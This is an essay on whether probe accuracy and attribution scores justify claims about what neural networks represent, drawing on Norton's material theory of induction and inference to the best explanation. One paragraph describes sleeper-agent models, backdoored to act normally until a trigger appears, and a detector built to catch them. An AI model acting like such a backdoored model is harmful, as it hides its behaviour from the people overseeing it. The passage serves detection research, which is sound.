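# Justifying inferences from probes and feature attribution to the internals of neural networks

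## What probes and attribution scores are taken to show

Probing and feature attribution are methods for studying a neural network after training. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the network's output for any input, but the calculation doesn't explain the output in terms a person could follow. Researchers in interpretability, the field that seeks such explanations, therefore look inside networks for properties people already understand, such as whether a word is a noun, whether a review is favourable, or whether a statement is true. Some train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from numbers the network computes internally. Others compute attribution scores, which rank the parts of an input by how much each contributed to the output. When the probe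 predicts well, or the expected words score highly, researchers often conclude that the network represents the property. That conclusion goes beyond the measurement, so it is an inductive inference and needs justification.

### Activations and linear probes

A network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer's output for a given input is its activation, a vector *h* of *d* numbers. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, pictures the network as cut in two at a chosen layer. The part below the cut turns an input *s* into the activation *h(s)*, and the part above turns *h(s)* into the output. In this simplest picture, the upper part receives information about *s* only through *h(s)*. In a language model, the cut is usually made at a single word position, so information can also reach the output through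 other positions.

For a property with two values, such as positive or negative sentiment, a linear probe has the form

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector *w* holds one weight for each number in the activation, *w·h* is the weighted sum, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe classifies an activation by which side of a flat boundary it falls on. To train the probe, researchers run labelled sentences through the network and store the activations, leaving the network's weights unchanged. They then adjust *w* and *b* to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. They test the probe on sentences not used in training, count an answer as "positive" when p exceeds one half, and compare the probe's accuracy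 with chance. If the probe beats chance, the property is decodable from that layer.

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They found that the probes separated the classes increasingly well at deeper layers, and attributed this to training, which forces the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. They proposed using probes to track what intermediate layers contribute, a more modest purpose than that of many later studies.

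A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space, describes a nonlinear (kernel-based) probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Using more flexible probes, however, makes success harder to interpret too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that a flexible enough probe may compute the property from other signals, or even fit noise when the test set is small.

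### Feature attribution

An attribution method scores how much each input feature or internal component contributed to a particular output. The simplest version deletes a word and measures how much the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how fast the output would change if each input number were changed slightly. A third approach treats large attention weights as a sign of importance. These weights are the proportions in which an attention head, a component of a language model, draws on earlier words. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, think attention patterns are far too weak a basis for strong conclusions about how information flows, and they point out that researchers can switch off many attention heads with little effect on performance. Barez and colleagues add in their survey that gradient maps can highlight features to which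 the model is insensitive, and that different methods can disagree substantially about the same input.

Even a correct attribution score for an input word supports a claim about a network's internals only when combined with a further premise about how the network could have produced its dependence on that word. Suppose a network labels "not a good film" as negative, and deleting "not" changes the label to positive. The label depends on "not", but the network might have an internal state for negation that reverses the sentiment of whatever follows, or it might have stored "not a good" as an unfavourable phrase. Two networks that differ in this way would give the same labels before and after the deletion, and if their output probabilities also match, "not" gets the same deletion score in both. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to test other inputs, such as "not a dull film", or examine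 the networks' internals.

### Four claims of rising strength

Papers often move from a measurement to a conclusion in a single sentence, and the sentence can carry any of four claims. For the sentiment of a review they are:

- Decodability: a probe can predict from the activations, better than chance, whether the review is positive.
- Use: the network's output depends on the information that the probe picked up.
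- Representation: some internal state stands for positive sentiment, and can therefore be wrong about a particular review.
- Generality: the finding holds for inputs or networks that the researchers did not test.

Decodability is weak evidence of representation because information can be present in a system that doesn't use it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. A network can likewise retain traces of earlier processing that no later layer uses.

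To get from decodability to use, researchers turn to interventions: they change an activation or a component and see how the output changes. One intervention removes the probe's direction from the activation, replacing *h* with

h̃ = h − ((h·w) / ‖w‖²) w.

Multiplying through gives w·h̃ = 0, so the original probe now returns the same answer for every sentence. If the network's own performance drops, this is evidence that it was using what the researchers removed. However, the drop may come from damage to some other property that shared the direction. If the output doesn't change, the network may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. In another intervention, activation patching, researchers take the relevant part of the activation from a sentence that has the property and insert it while the network processes a sentence that lacks it. If the output shifts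 towards the property, the inserted part carried information that the network uses.

For some purposes, it is enough that information can be decoded from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. The detector takes the difference between the average activations on two small sets of prompts, for instance ones in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and scores new inputs along that direction. It separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Such a detector can work even if nobody knows whether the model uses the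 direction, but to be useful it must also work on prompts outside the test set.

Calling an activation a representation claims more than that the network uses it. In machine learning, "representation" often means any internal activation, and in that sense every network has representations by definition. Here it means an internal entity that stands for something else, as in Chalmers (2025), *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that a representation has the function of encoding information about things outside the system and so driving appropriate behaviour. Correlation with those things is not enough. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses them as a record of it, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes.

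A state that represents something can also misrepresent it. In Harding's example, a language model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That suggestion makes sense only if some state can misrepresent a noun as a verb. On her account, a state is incorrect when it leads the rest of the network to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. Harding makes the possibility of such errors one of her criteria for representation, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes that it belongs in a diagnostic list. Whichever view is right, anyone who claims that a state represents sentiment still has to explain which reviews it gets wrong.

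Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the state that does the representing, from the content, which is what that state represents. Interpretability researchers tend to use "feature" for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* documents this in well-known papers in the field, where a feature is sometimes a direction in activation space and sometimes a dog's snout. A probe can point to a candidate vehicle, the direction *w*. The content comes from the labels the researchers chose, and many other labels might have fitted those activations about as well. Williams and colleagues describe the general problem as explaining what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

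Generality differs a little from the other three, since any of them can be general or local. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what would justify carrying a finding from one language model to another, and studies this using attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word). The models were four sizes of Pythia, a family released for research, with nine training runs of each size from different random starting points. Such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in nearly all of the models, but their position in the network varied considerably more than this timing. A finding can therefore carry over in one respect and not in another. This was also close to the easiest test of generality, because every model had the same kind of architecture and the same training data. Trott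 also notes that a head's attention pattern does not by itself establish its function.

### A probe that reads one word

Suppose the probe is fitted to 1,000 reviews, 500 positive and 500 negative, and the word "wonderful" occurs in 450 of the positive reviews and 50 of the negative ones. One number in the activation is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, and the probe uses only that number. The best-fitting values are then about 4.4 for its weight and −2.2 for *b*, so the predicted probability of "positive" is 0.9 with the word and 0.1 without it.

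| Reviews | Number | Probe's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with "wonderful" | 450 | Positive | Yes |
| Positive, without it | 50 | Negative | No |
| Negative, with "wonderful" | 50 | Positive | No |
| Negative, without it | 450 | Negative | Yes |

The probe classifies the sentiment of 900 out of 1,000 reviews correctly (90%). If these reviews were held out from training, the result shows that sentiment can be decoded from the network's activations for similar reviews, since guessing would get about 500 right, give or take 16. The probe's prediction carries about 0.53 bits of information about a review's sentiment, out of a possible 1.

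The probe's score doesn't measure whether the network uses the information, because it can be computed without running the upper half of the network. If that half were replaced with one that multiplied the number the probe reads by zero, the probe would still score 90%.

Suppose researchers then set the number to 0 in reviews that contain "wonderful", and the network's classification flips from positive to negative. This shows that the network uses the number, but leaves open what the number represents. It could represent positive sentiment and be wrong about 100 of the 1,000 reviews, or represent the presence of the word "wonderful" and be right about all of them. The probe's 90% score fits both readings. Looking at what later layers do with the number would help to decide between them. If they use the number to classify a review as positive, for example, that gives some support to the sentiment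 reading. But the probe's score doesn't provide that evidence.

The result can easily fail to generalize. The same probe scores 50% on a new collection in which 250 reviews of each kind contain the word, and 10% on one in which the original proportions are reversed. The original score also gives no reason to expect that a second network contains such a number.

A careful researcher would test the probe separately on the 100 reviews where the presence or absence of "wonderful" doesn't match the sentiment. The probe would get all of them wrong, showing that it relies on the word. But the researcher would only think to run this test if they knew enough about this collection of reviews to suspect "wonderful". In a collection where no single word predicted sentiment much better than chance, the same 90% accuracy would support a stronger conclusion.

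### One warrant or many

The warrant for an inference is whatever makes it reasonable to draw that conclusion from that evidence. A global warrant would be a single justification for every good inference from probe scores, attribution scores and similar evidence to a network's internals, whatever the network or property. A case-by-case warrant justifies only one inference, using facts about one network, one property and one data set. An intermediate position is that each method has its own warrant, so one justification covers all sound uses of probing and a different one covers all sound uses of attribution.

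In the review example, someone who wants a global warrant might say that the step from 90% to "the network represents sentiment" is good exactly when representation is the best explanation of the score, which is roughly explanationism. Someone who judges case by case, following John Norton's material theory of induction, would ask for the local facts, such as how often "wonderful" occurs in each kind of review and whether later layers use that number. The method-level view resembles the advice in Barez and colleagues' survey, which applies to probing in general. According to the survey, probing can properly be used to establish that information is present or to generate hypotheses for causal tests, but not to claim that the model uses the information.

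A study has to report different things depending on whether the warrant applies to a method as a whole or only to a particular case. If it applies to the method, researchers could validate a type of probe once and then rely on it for new properties. If it applies only case by case, a long record of success with parts of speech does not by itself support a probe for truthfulness. Researchers would have to show that the facts that made the earlier inferences good also hold in the new case.

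Every good inference can have a warrant without there being a global warrant, one that all good inferences share. In symbols, with W(w, i) for "w warrants i", ∀i ∃w W(w, i) does not entail ∃w ∀i W(w, i). Two inferences are enough for a counterexample. The first goes from the 90% score to decodability in similar future reviews, and its warrant is that the test reviews came from the same source as the future ones. The second goes from the flipped verdict to the network's use of the decoded information, and its warrant is that the intervention changed nothing else that matters. If these are the only warrants, each inference has one, but neither warrant supports both.

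Philosophers call the mistake a quantifier-shift fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reports that Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha accuse David Hume of it. They argue that Hume was entitled to say only that each inductive inference presupposes something, but he claimed that all of them presuppose the same principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

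Exposing the fallacy removes one bad argument for the global view, but a single rule that justifies all these inferences may still exist. Inferences that rest on different premises can still share a rule. Two researchers, for example, can start from quite different background facts and both update their probabilities by Bayes' theorem. A defender of case-by-case warrant therefore has to show that no shared rule justifies the inferences.

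A global warrant is worth arguing over only if it adds some justification that the local facts do not already supply. Joining every local fact about every network into one statement would not meet this condition. The statement would license every good inference, but anyone relying on it would still have to check the same facts about the same networks.

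## Two accounts of what justifies an induction

Philosophers of science disagree about whether all good inductive inferences have the same justification. Explanationists hold that an induction is reasonable when its conclusion is part of the best explanation of the evidence, whatever the subject. The philosopher John Norton argues that no rule covers every case and that each good induction depends on facts about its own subject. He calls this the material theory of induction, in contrast to "formal" theories, which judge an inference by whether it fits a general pattern.

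### Inference to the best explanation

The phrase "inference to the best explanation" comes from a 1965 paper by Gilbert Harman. In his account, one infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any rival. Detectives reason this way when they conclude that the butler did it, as do physicists when they conclude that atoms exist. Harman suggested that the better hypothesis might be simpler, more plausible or less ad hoc, or might explain more. However, Norton points out in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) that Harman left open how to judge which hypothesis is better.

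Harman also argued that enumerative induction, the step from "some As are B" to "all As are B", is a case of inference to the best explanation. If every marble someone has drawn from a bag so far is black, this could be because all the marbles in the bag are black, or because the person can see into the bag and is picking out the black ones. Generalising is reasonable while the first explanation is better, but not once there is good evidence of picking. The pattern "some, therefore all" doesn't include this comparison. If the comparison justifies the generalisation, then enumerative induction needs no separate justification, and the same rule covers the inferences about the marbles, the butler and the atoms.

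This argument needs care, because "all the marbles are black" doesn't really explain why a particular marble is black. A better explanation would be that the factory fills such bags from a vat of black glass. That explanation implies the generalisation, so explanationists can still say that we infer it from the best explanation.

Peter Lipton, whose 2004 monograph is a standard defence of explanationism, proposed that the "best" explanation is the "loveliest", the one that would provide the most understanding. Inferring the likeliest explanation is good advice but useless as a rule of induction, because the rule is supposed to help us find out what is likely. The loveliest explanation is not always the likeliest. "Opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power" is very likely true but explains almost nothing, while a conspiracy theory may tie together dozens of odd facts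 and be very unlikely.

Lipton nevertheless argues that loveliness is a guide to likeliness. The qualities he says make an explanation lovely include precision, scope, simplicity, a specified mechanism and fit with background belief. This makes explanationism a substantive claim, since it would be false if lovely explanations usually turned out wrong. But unlike the other qualities, fit with background belief depends on what people already know about the subject, so local information affects how explanations are ranked from the start.

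### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen objected that the best available explanation may only be the best of a bad lot. People can compare only the explanations they have thought of, and the true one may not be among them. Let *L* be the claim that the true explanation is on the list, and let *H* be the best explanation on it. Since *H* can be true only if *L* is,

P(H) = P(H | L) × P(L).

Suppose *H* is correctly ranked first and has a probability of 0.9 if the truth is on the list. If there is only a 0.3 chance that the truth is on the list, the probability of *H* is 0.27, so *H* is probably false even though the ranking is correct.

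Lipton's version of the rule allows the inference only if the best explanation is sufficiently good. This excludes cases where every candidate is plainly poor. It doesn't help when the best candidate looks excellent but nobody has thought of a truer one, as when Newton's theory of gravity explained the motions of the planets before anyone had conceived of general relativity.

Sometimes background knowledge shows that the list is complete. If one of four people on a boat at sea dies violently, either one of the other three is the killer or the death was a suicide or an accident. *P(L)* is then close to 1 and the objection has little force. Norton regards this as the surest way to get from "better than its rivals" to "best", but he thinks scientists can seldom do this and more often assume that theorists have been inventive enough to think of every serious candidate.

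Explanationists also reply that scientists rank explanations using theories they already hold, and that the ranking is unlikely to be reliable unless those theories are roughly true. Scientists adopted many of these theories as the best explanations of earlier evidence, so the explanations they considered then must have included something close to the truth. This is a good reply to anyone who grants that scientists rank theories well but denies that they are any good at thinking of true ones. It helps less in a young field with few established theories. It also makes the reliability of each new inference depend on the truth of particular background theories, which is close to Norton's view.

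### Bismuth and wax

*A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) starts with two inferences of the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do. The first is so secure that chemistry texts routinely report the melting points of elements from measurements on a few samples. The second is weak, so their shared form can't be what makes the first one good.

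Requiring the As to belong to a uniform class would help enumerative induction only if the requirement specified which respects matter, because bismuth and wax are each uniform in some respects and varied in others. Norton argues that nobody can specify those respects in general terms. If the requirement doesn't mention chemistry, "uniform" means only "such that enumerative induction works", and the rule becomes circular.

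Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" raises the same difficulty. Something is grue if it is green and examined before some future time T, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds first examined after T. W. V. O. Quine replied that green is a natural kind term and grue is not. Norton answers that there is no universal account of natural kinds, and that scientists identify them from the central terms of their current theories. A rule repaired by restricting induction to natural kinds therefore depends on those theories.

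He finds the same dependence in other rules. Under one of them, evidence supports any hypothesis that entails it. The hypothesis "a triangle's angles add up to 180° and Freudian psychology is true" entails the measurement that the angles add up to 180°, but that measurement does not support Freudian psychology. It does support Euclid's parallel postulate if space has the same curvature everywhere, because the angle sum then settles how parallels behave. Another rule, that scientists should prefer the simplest curve through their data, works only if they plot the right variables. Astronomers plot a planet's position against time rather than the day of the week because of what they believe about planets.

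Alan Baker responds by keeping the simple patterns as defaults, which we follow unless there is some reason not to, much as we may say that lightning strikes the tallest object, other things being equal. Norton (2021) objects in *Author's responses* that a default has to be right most of the time, and that the inference "all observed Fs have been G, therefore the next F will be G" is nearly always wrong if F and G can be anything. It seems reliable because people choose examples such as green emeralds, where they already know that the inference works.

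Norton's survey is itself inductive, however. He examines a sample of rules, finds that each fails in a similar way, and concludes that others will fail too. In *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*, Reiss (2019) agrees that the existing rules fail but notes that this doesn't show that no formal theory will ever succeed. By Norton's own standards, the step from the rules he examined to all possible rules would need its own warranting fact. McCaskey (2020) disputes Norton's suggestion that philosophers had sought formal rules for millennia. He traces the dominance of such rules to the victory of Richard Whately's formal approach over an older, material one that he associates with Francis Bacon and William Whewell.

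### How a fact replaces the rule

In Norton's account, the bismuth inference is good because samples of a chemical element are generally uniform in their physical properties, with exceptions such as sulphur, which has several solid forms with different melting points. Someone who knows this can measure one sample and draw a conclusion about the rest without needing a rule that leads from "some" to "all". There is no such fact about wax, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

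Norton argues that a fact can permit an inference, as a rule does, and that facts already do this in deductive logic. "If A, then B" is a statement about the world that can be true or false, and anyone who accepts it may infer B from A because of what the sentence means. "Samples of an element generally have the same melting point" permits inferences in a similar way, except that "generally" leaves some risk of error.

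Norton also has an argument that doesn't depend on surveying rules. An induction adds something to its premises, so there are possible worlds in which that kind of addition regularly turns out false. For example, predicting a snowy winter from a record of snowy winters works where the climate is stable but fails where it is warming. Anyone who makes the prediction therefore assumes that the climate is stable enough, and if that is true, the prediction needs no other warrant. A general rule would also add something to the premises, so it too would fail in some worlds. Using it would assume that ours isn't one of them, so the justification would still end in a fact.

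This argument distinguishes bad luck from bad reasoning. Someone who predicts a snowy winter in a stable climate has made a good inference, and is only unlucky if no snow falls. The same prediction in a warming climate is a bad inference, even if it happens to snow.

The argument doesn't yet rule out a single fact that warrants every induction. The best-known candidate is John Stuart Mill's principle that nature is uniform. Norton replies that nature varies in most respects, and that the principle is useful only with the particular laws and facts that specify the respects in which nature is uniform.

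Norton illustrates the need for facts with the series 1, 3, 5, 7. It could continue as the odd numbers (9, 11, 13), the odd primes if 1 is counted as prime (11, 13, 17), or the decimal digits of 359/2,645 (2, 7, 7). The four numbers give no reason to prefer any of these. If they came from a lottery machine, every number still in the machine is equally likely to come next.

The same series appears in Galileo's law of fall. The distances that a body falls in successive equal intervals of time stand in the ratios 1 to 3 to 5 to 7, and Norton asks what could have justified continuing with 9. Galileo couldn't fix a precise unit of time, but he stated that the ratios were the same for any unit. That fact nearly settles the matter. Let *D(t)* be the total distance fallen after *t* units, with *D(1)* = 1. If a unit *k* times as long gives the same ratios, then

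D(kt) / D(k) = D(t) / D(1), so D(kt) = D(k) × D(t).

For a distance that grows with time, the only solutions are *D(t)* = *t^p*, where *p* is a positive number. The distance fallen in interval *t* is then *t^p* − (*t* − 1)*^p*. The second distance is three times the first, so 2*^p* − 1 = 3 and *p* = 2. The distance in interval *t* is therefore *t*² − (*t* − 1)² = 2*t* − 1, which gives the odd numbers. The primes fail the test because doubling the unit merges 1, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 into 4, 12, 24, which are in the ratio 1 to 3 to 6 instead of the original 1 to 3 to 5.

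Galileo didn't have the mathematics to prove this in general, though a correspondent reported that he gave the invariance as a reason for the odd-number rule. Given the invariance, a single measured ratio is enough to fix the whole series. The inference could still fail if the choice of unit does matter, but an experimenter can test that with other units. Norton thinks this is a practical advantage of looking for facts. It is hard to say how reliable the pattern "some, therefore all" is, but much easier to investigate whether samples of an element melt at the same temperature.

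### Does explanation add anything?

In his 2021 book, Norton applies the same treatment to inference to the best explanation. He examined well-known scientific examples, hoping to find a feature of good explanations that gives them support, but reports finding none. The examples instead share a loose two-step pattern.

In the first step, scientists prefer one hypothesis to its rivals. The preferred hypothesis fits the evidence, and each rival either contradicts the evidence or has what Norton calls an evidential debt, meaning that it needs a further assumption for which there is no evidence. Einstein found in 1915 that general relativity accounted for a slow turning of Mercury's orbit, about 45 seconds of arc per century, without any special hypothesis. Newtonian astronomers could explain the turning by supposing there was unseen matter near the Sun, but they had no evidence for the matter.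 On Norton's analysis, this lack of evidence counted against the Newtonian explanation, which would have been admissible if someone had found evidence for the matter.

The second step concludes that a hypothesis better than these rivals is the best of all, and so true. The bad-lot objection applies to this step, which Norton considers the weaker of the two.

Lipton's main example was Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in a Vienna maternity hospital in the 1840s. One of the hospital's two divisions had a much higher death rate from childbed fever. Semmelweis noticed that doctors there attended deliveries after performing autopsies, and when he made them disinfect their hands, the difference in death rates disappeared. Lipton thinks Semmelweis inferred the best explanation of the difference. Norton thinks he applied Mill's method of difference, which says that if two situations differ in only one respect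 and only one of them shows the effect, that respect is the cause.

This disagreement is partly verbal. Lipton held that we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a causal difference between them, so someone who finds the difference has found the explanation. Norton allows that fitting the evidence without contradiction or debt might count as explanation in a thin sense, but he denies that explanation in any richer sense provides support of its own.

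Davey (2020), in *Inference to the Best Explanation and Norton's Material Theory of Induction*, splits Norton's theory into two independent claims. He accepts that facts license inductions but rejects the claim that there are no universal rules. He is also unpersuaded by Norton's case against reducing all induction to inference to the best explanation. On this view, one rule applies everywhere but leads to different conclusions in different settings because the facts differ.

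Davey also asked what facts could justify the step from "better" to "best", and found none. In his reply, Norton agrees that the step is unjustified as a general principle. He says he was only describing what the examples have in common, and that each still needs its own facts to justify it. He then repeats his earlier complaint that no one has defined explanation precisely enough to determine which inferences the rule supports. Paul Thagard attempted this in the 1970s, using a range of scientific examples that Norton praises. Thagard judged explanations by how many kinds of fact they cover, how simple they are, and how closely they resemble accepted explanations. He conceded that these criteria can conflict, but gave no rule for settling the conflicts.

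The melting points don't settle whether Norton or Davey is right, because an explanationist can account for them too. The samples of bismuth melted at the same temperature because of their atomic make-up, which all other bismuth shares. The samples of wax did so because they happened to be similar mixtures, so the explanation doesn't extend to other wax. Comparing explanations therefore correctly supports generalizing about bismuth but not about wax. But making that comparison requires knowing that bismuth is an element and wax is a family of mixtures, which are the facts Norton cites.

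One way to make the issue precise is to ask whether explanatory merit matters once the facts are in. Let *E* be the evidence, *F* the background facts, and *X* the statement that *H* is the best explanation of *E*. Explanation adds nothing if

P(H | E, F, X) = P(H | E, F).

William Roche and Elliott Sober defend a claim of this kind in a 2013 paper whose title begins "Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant". The equation is plausible for bismuth. If someone knows that samples of an element melt at the same temperature and has measured one sample of bismuth, learning that "all bismuth melts at 271 °C" is also part of a lovely explanation should not make them more confident that it is true.

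The equation is less plausible when researchers haven't yet spelled out the relevant facts. Charles Darwin argued that upland geese, which rarely go near water, have webbed feet because their ancestors were aquatic. A naturalist may recognise that this explains the feet far better than separate creation does, without being able to list all the knowledge of birds and inheritance behind that judgement. Learning that the explanation is good then gives the naturalist information, because it indicates that the facts, once spelled out, will favour the hypothesis. Explanation therefore has a practical role in finding good inferences, but explanationists claim a larger role for it.

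Jonathan Livengood and Daniel Korman defend a more modest role for explanation. According to Norton, they argue that a person loses the justification for believing a prediction on coming to believe that no suitable explanatory link connects it with the facts it concerns. This seems right, but in the bismuth case the warranting fact can supply the link, because the samples' shared make-up explains both past and future measurements.

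Norton is more convincing about what supports a particular inference. In the worked examples, which explanation is best depends on the background facts, and no one has stated a measure of explanatory merit that gives the right verdicts without them. Davey is right, though, that this doesn't rule out a universal rule that takes the facts as inputs. Norton's evidence against such a rule is a record of failed attempts, which is a good reason not to rely on the rule until someone states it, but doesn't prove that no one will.

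### Norms, purposes and useful falsehoods

Some critics accept most of Norton's case against universal rules but doubt that facts are enough to replace them. In *The Facts of the Matter*, Steel argues that the main disputes between theories of induction are about norms, meaning what induction should aim at and what standards it should meet. Two statisticians might agree on every fact about a drug trial and still disagree about whether to use a method that limits how often they make false claims in the long run or one that reports the probability that this drug works. More facts about the drug wouldn't settle their disagreement. Steel therefore thinks a theory like Norton's also has to explain how the right aims and standards depend on the features of a case.

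Reiss lists six things besides facts that drive inductions: theories, idealisations, purposes, and ethical, methodological and conceptual norms. His example of a theory is René-Just Haüy's, which held that every crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. The theory was false, because some substances crystallise in more than one form, but chemists used it to generalise from one crystal of a substance to all of them. Norton requires the warranting fact to be true and otherwise calls the inference a fallacy. Here he can appeal to the weaker claim that crystalline substances *generally* have a single form, which is true. In Norton's view, this claim justified Marie Curie's generalisation about radium chloride from a few specks.

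Idealisations are assumptions that researchers know or suspect to be false and use anyway. Reiss takes an example from the statistician David Freedman, about probation officers who cite people for violations. Suppose an investigator finds 17 citations in 100 cases. If the cases are independent, the estimated citation rate of 0.17 has a standard error of about 0.038. But if the chance of a citation is 0.5 when the previous case led to one and 0.1 when it didn't, the standard error is about 0.058, roughly 50% larger, and a difference that looked statistically significant may no longer be so. The second model may be more realistic, but it is still an idealisation, and whether it is good enough depends on what the investigator wants to know.

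Norton could reply that the induction is warranted by the fact that the model differs too little from the real process to change the conclusion. This can be true even though the model is false. But what counts as "too little" depends on the purpose, so he would concede part of Reiss's point.

Richard Rudner's 1953 argument brings ethical norms into induction. Anyone who accepts or rejects a hypothesis risks being wrong, and reducing the risk of accepting a falsehood increases the risk of rejecting a truth. How to balance the two depends on how bad each error would be, as when regulators decide whether a drug is safe. Norton answers that scientists mostly report how the evidence bears on a hypothesis and leave its consequences aside. Reiss replies that the balance matters in medicine, climate science and social research, because results there have direct consequences and effects are often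 small. Their positions are compatible if the facts determine how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis and the norms determine how much support is enough to act on. A complete justification for accepting a conclusion would then include a standard for sufficient support as well as the facts. Requiring a standard doesn't help explanationism, since the appropriate standard can also vary from case to case.

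### Where the chain of facts ends

If a fact justifies each induction, someone had to learn that fact, presumably by another induction, which needed its own fact to justify it. This resembles David Hume's problem of induction. Someone who justifies a rule of induction by its past success is using induction. The argument is circular if they use the same rule, and if they use a different one, that rule needs a justification too, and so on without end.

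Norton argues that his version of the regress is less serious. Each step up in a formal theory is an induction about inductions, which no scientist ever carries out, whereas each step back in the material theory is ordinary science. For example, chemists believe that samples of bismuth are alike because they believe that samples of any given element are alike, and they base that belief on many measurements and what they know about atoms. Norton doesn't claim to know how such chains end. They might end harmlessly in plain facts of experience, and nobody has shown that they must be endless or circular. In *A material dissolution of the problem of induction* (2014), Norton adds that attempts to recreate Hume's problem for his theory assume a strict hierarchy of facts, which he rejects.

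Some critics reply that this fails to dissolve Hume's problem, which is what Norton developed the theory to do. They have a point, because a regress that no one has shown to be harmful may still leave the first fact unjustified. Peden, who defends Norton against an objection by Richard Dawid, adapts an argument meant to justify induction in general to the one induction that Dawid discusses. But the regress doesn't favour explanationism. The natural defence of inference to the best explanation is that its reliability best explains its successes, and that defence uses the rule it is meant to support.

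The regress seldom causes trouble in an established science, because people who disagree about an inference can usually trace it back to facts they all accept. It is more pressing in a new field, where there are few such facts.

### Two tests for a family of inferences

A similar question about scope arises in the debate over scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least roughly true. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender distinguish wholesale arguments for realism, which concern successful theories in general, from retail arguments, which concern a particular theory or entity. One wholesale argument is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true. Jean Perrin made a retail argument for atoms early in the twentieth century, when he showed that about a dozen different ways of measuring Avogadro's number, which can be used to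 calculate the size of atoms, yielded roughly the same value. This agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if there were no atoms.

A retail argument can use inference to the best explanation, as Perrin's arguably did. "Wholesale" and "retail" describe how much an argument is meant to establish, whereas explanationism and the material theory are about what makes an argument good. Someone who argues case by case may therefore still rely on a universal rule.

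A family of inferences is a group that goes from the same kind of evidence to the same kind of conclusion. If explanationism gives a family a global warrant, the same comparison of explanations should settle every instance. A researcher can test this by writing down the rival explanations and the standard for ranking them, then applying both to cases where the right answer is already known. The comparison may include background facts, but the researcher has to say in advance which facts to look up. Otherwise, the researcher could repair any failure afterwards by adding whatever fact gives the right verdict.

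Inferences about melting points fail this test if the researcher may use only the measurements, because the measurements support a general explanation as strongly for wax as for bismuth. The inferences do much better if the researcher may also look up whether each substance is an element. But then a fact about elements provides most of the justification, and comparing explanations adds little.

The material theory suggests a different question, which is whether each instance depends on a fact of its own. To test this, a researcher names a candidate fact and compares two cases that have the same evidence but differ in whether the fact holds. If the inference is good only where the fact holds, the fact is at least part of what justifies it. For example, one sample of a wax made of a single pure hydrocarbon is enough to infer the wax's melting point, because a pure hydrocarbon has a definite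 melting point.

It also matters how much the fact covers. The uniformity of elements covers lead and tin as well as bismuth, so it justifies all three inferences, though it is narrower than a universal rule. The fact about how often "wonderful" occurred in the film reviews covered only one collection.

Both tests can have the answer yes. This would happen if one comparison gave the right verdict in every case, but only after the researcher had supplied a separate fact for each. That result would fit Davey's view, though researchers would still have to find the facts even with the general rule. Norton accepts that a fact can warrant an inference even if no one has identified it, but a researcher who wants to defend the inference to others has to name the fact and give evidence for it.

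## Decoding grammar from language models and mental states from brain scans

The simplest candidate for a global warrant is a rule about decodability: if a probe can predict a property from a system's activations, the system represents that property. Computational linguists relied on something like this rule to look for grammar in language models, and neuroscientists did the same to look for mental states in brain scans. The rule is convenient because applying it requires knowing only the probe's accuracy, but researchers in both fields have found cases where it seems to give the wrong answer.

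### Early probes for grammar

Much of the early work was on ELMo and BERT, two language models released in 2018. Both turn each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. They can therefore give "love" different vectors in "love is blind", where it is the subject, and "greed can blind love", where it is the object.

These vectors improved results on many language tasks, and researchers trained probes to find out what the models had learned. The probes were trained to predict parts of speech, named entities (such as people and places) and syntactic dependencies, which link each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. They did well, and many researchers took their success as evidence that the models encoded grammar. In 2019, Ian Tenney and colleagues went further and argued that BERT processes language in stages, with parts of speech mattering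 most in the earlier layers and named entities in the later ones.

Both models are tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the same kinds of probe, and the main objections to probing come from studies of this period.

### Random labels for every word

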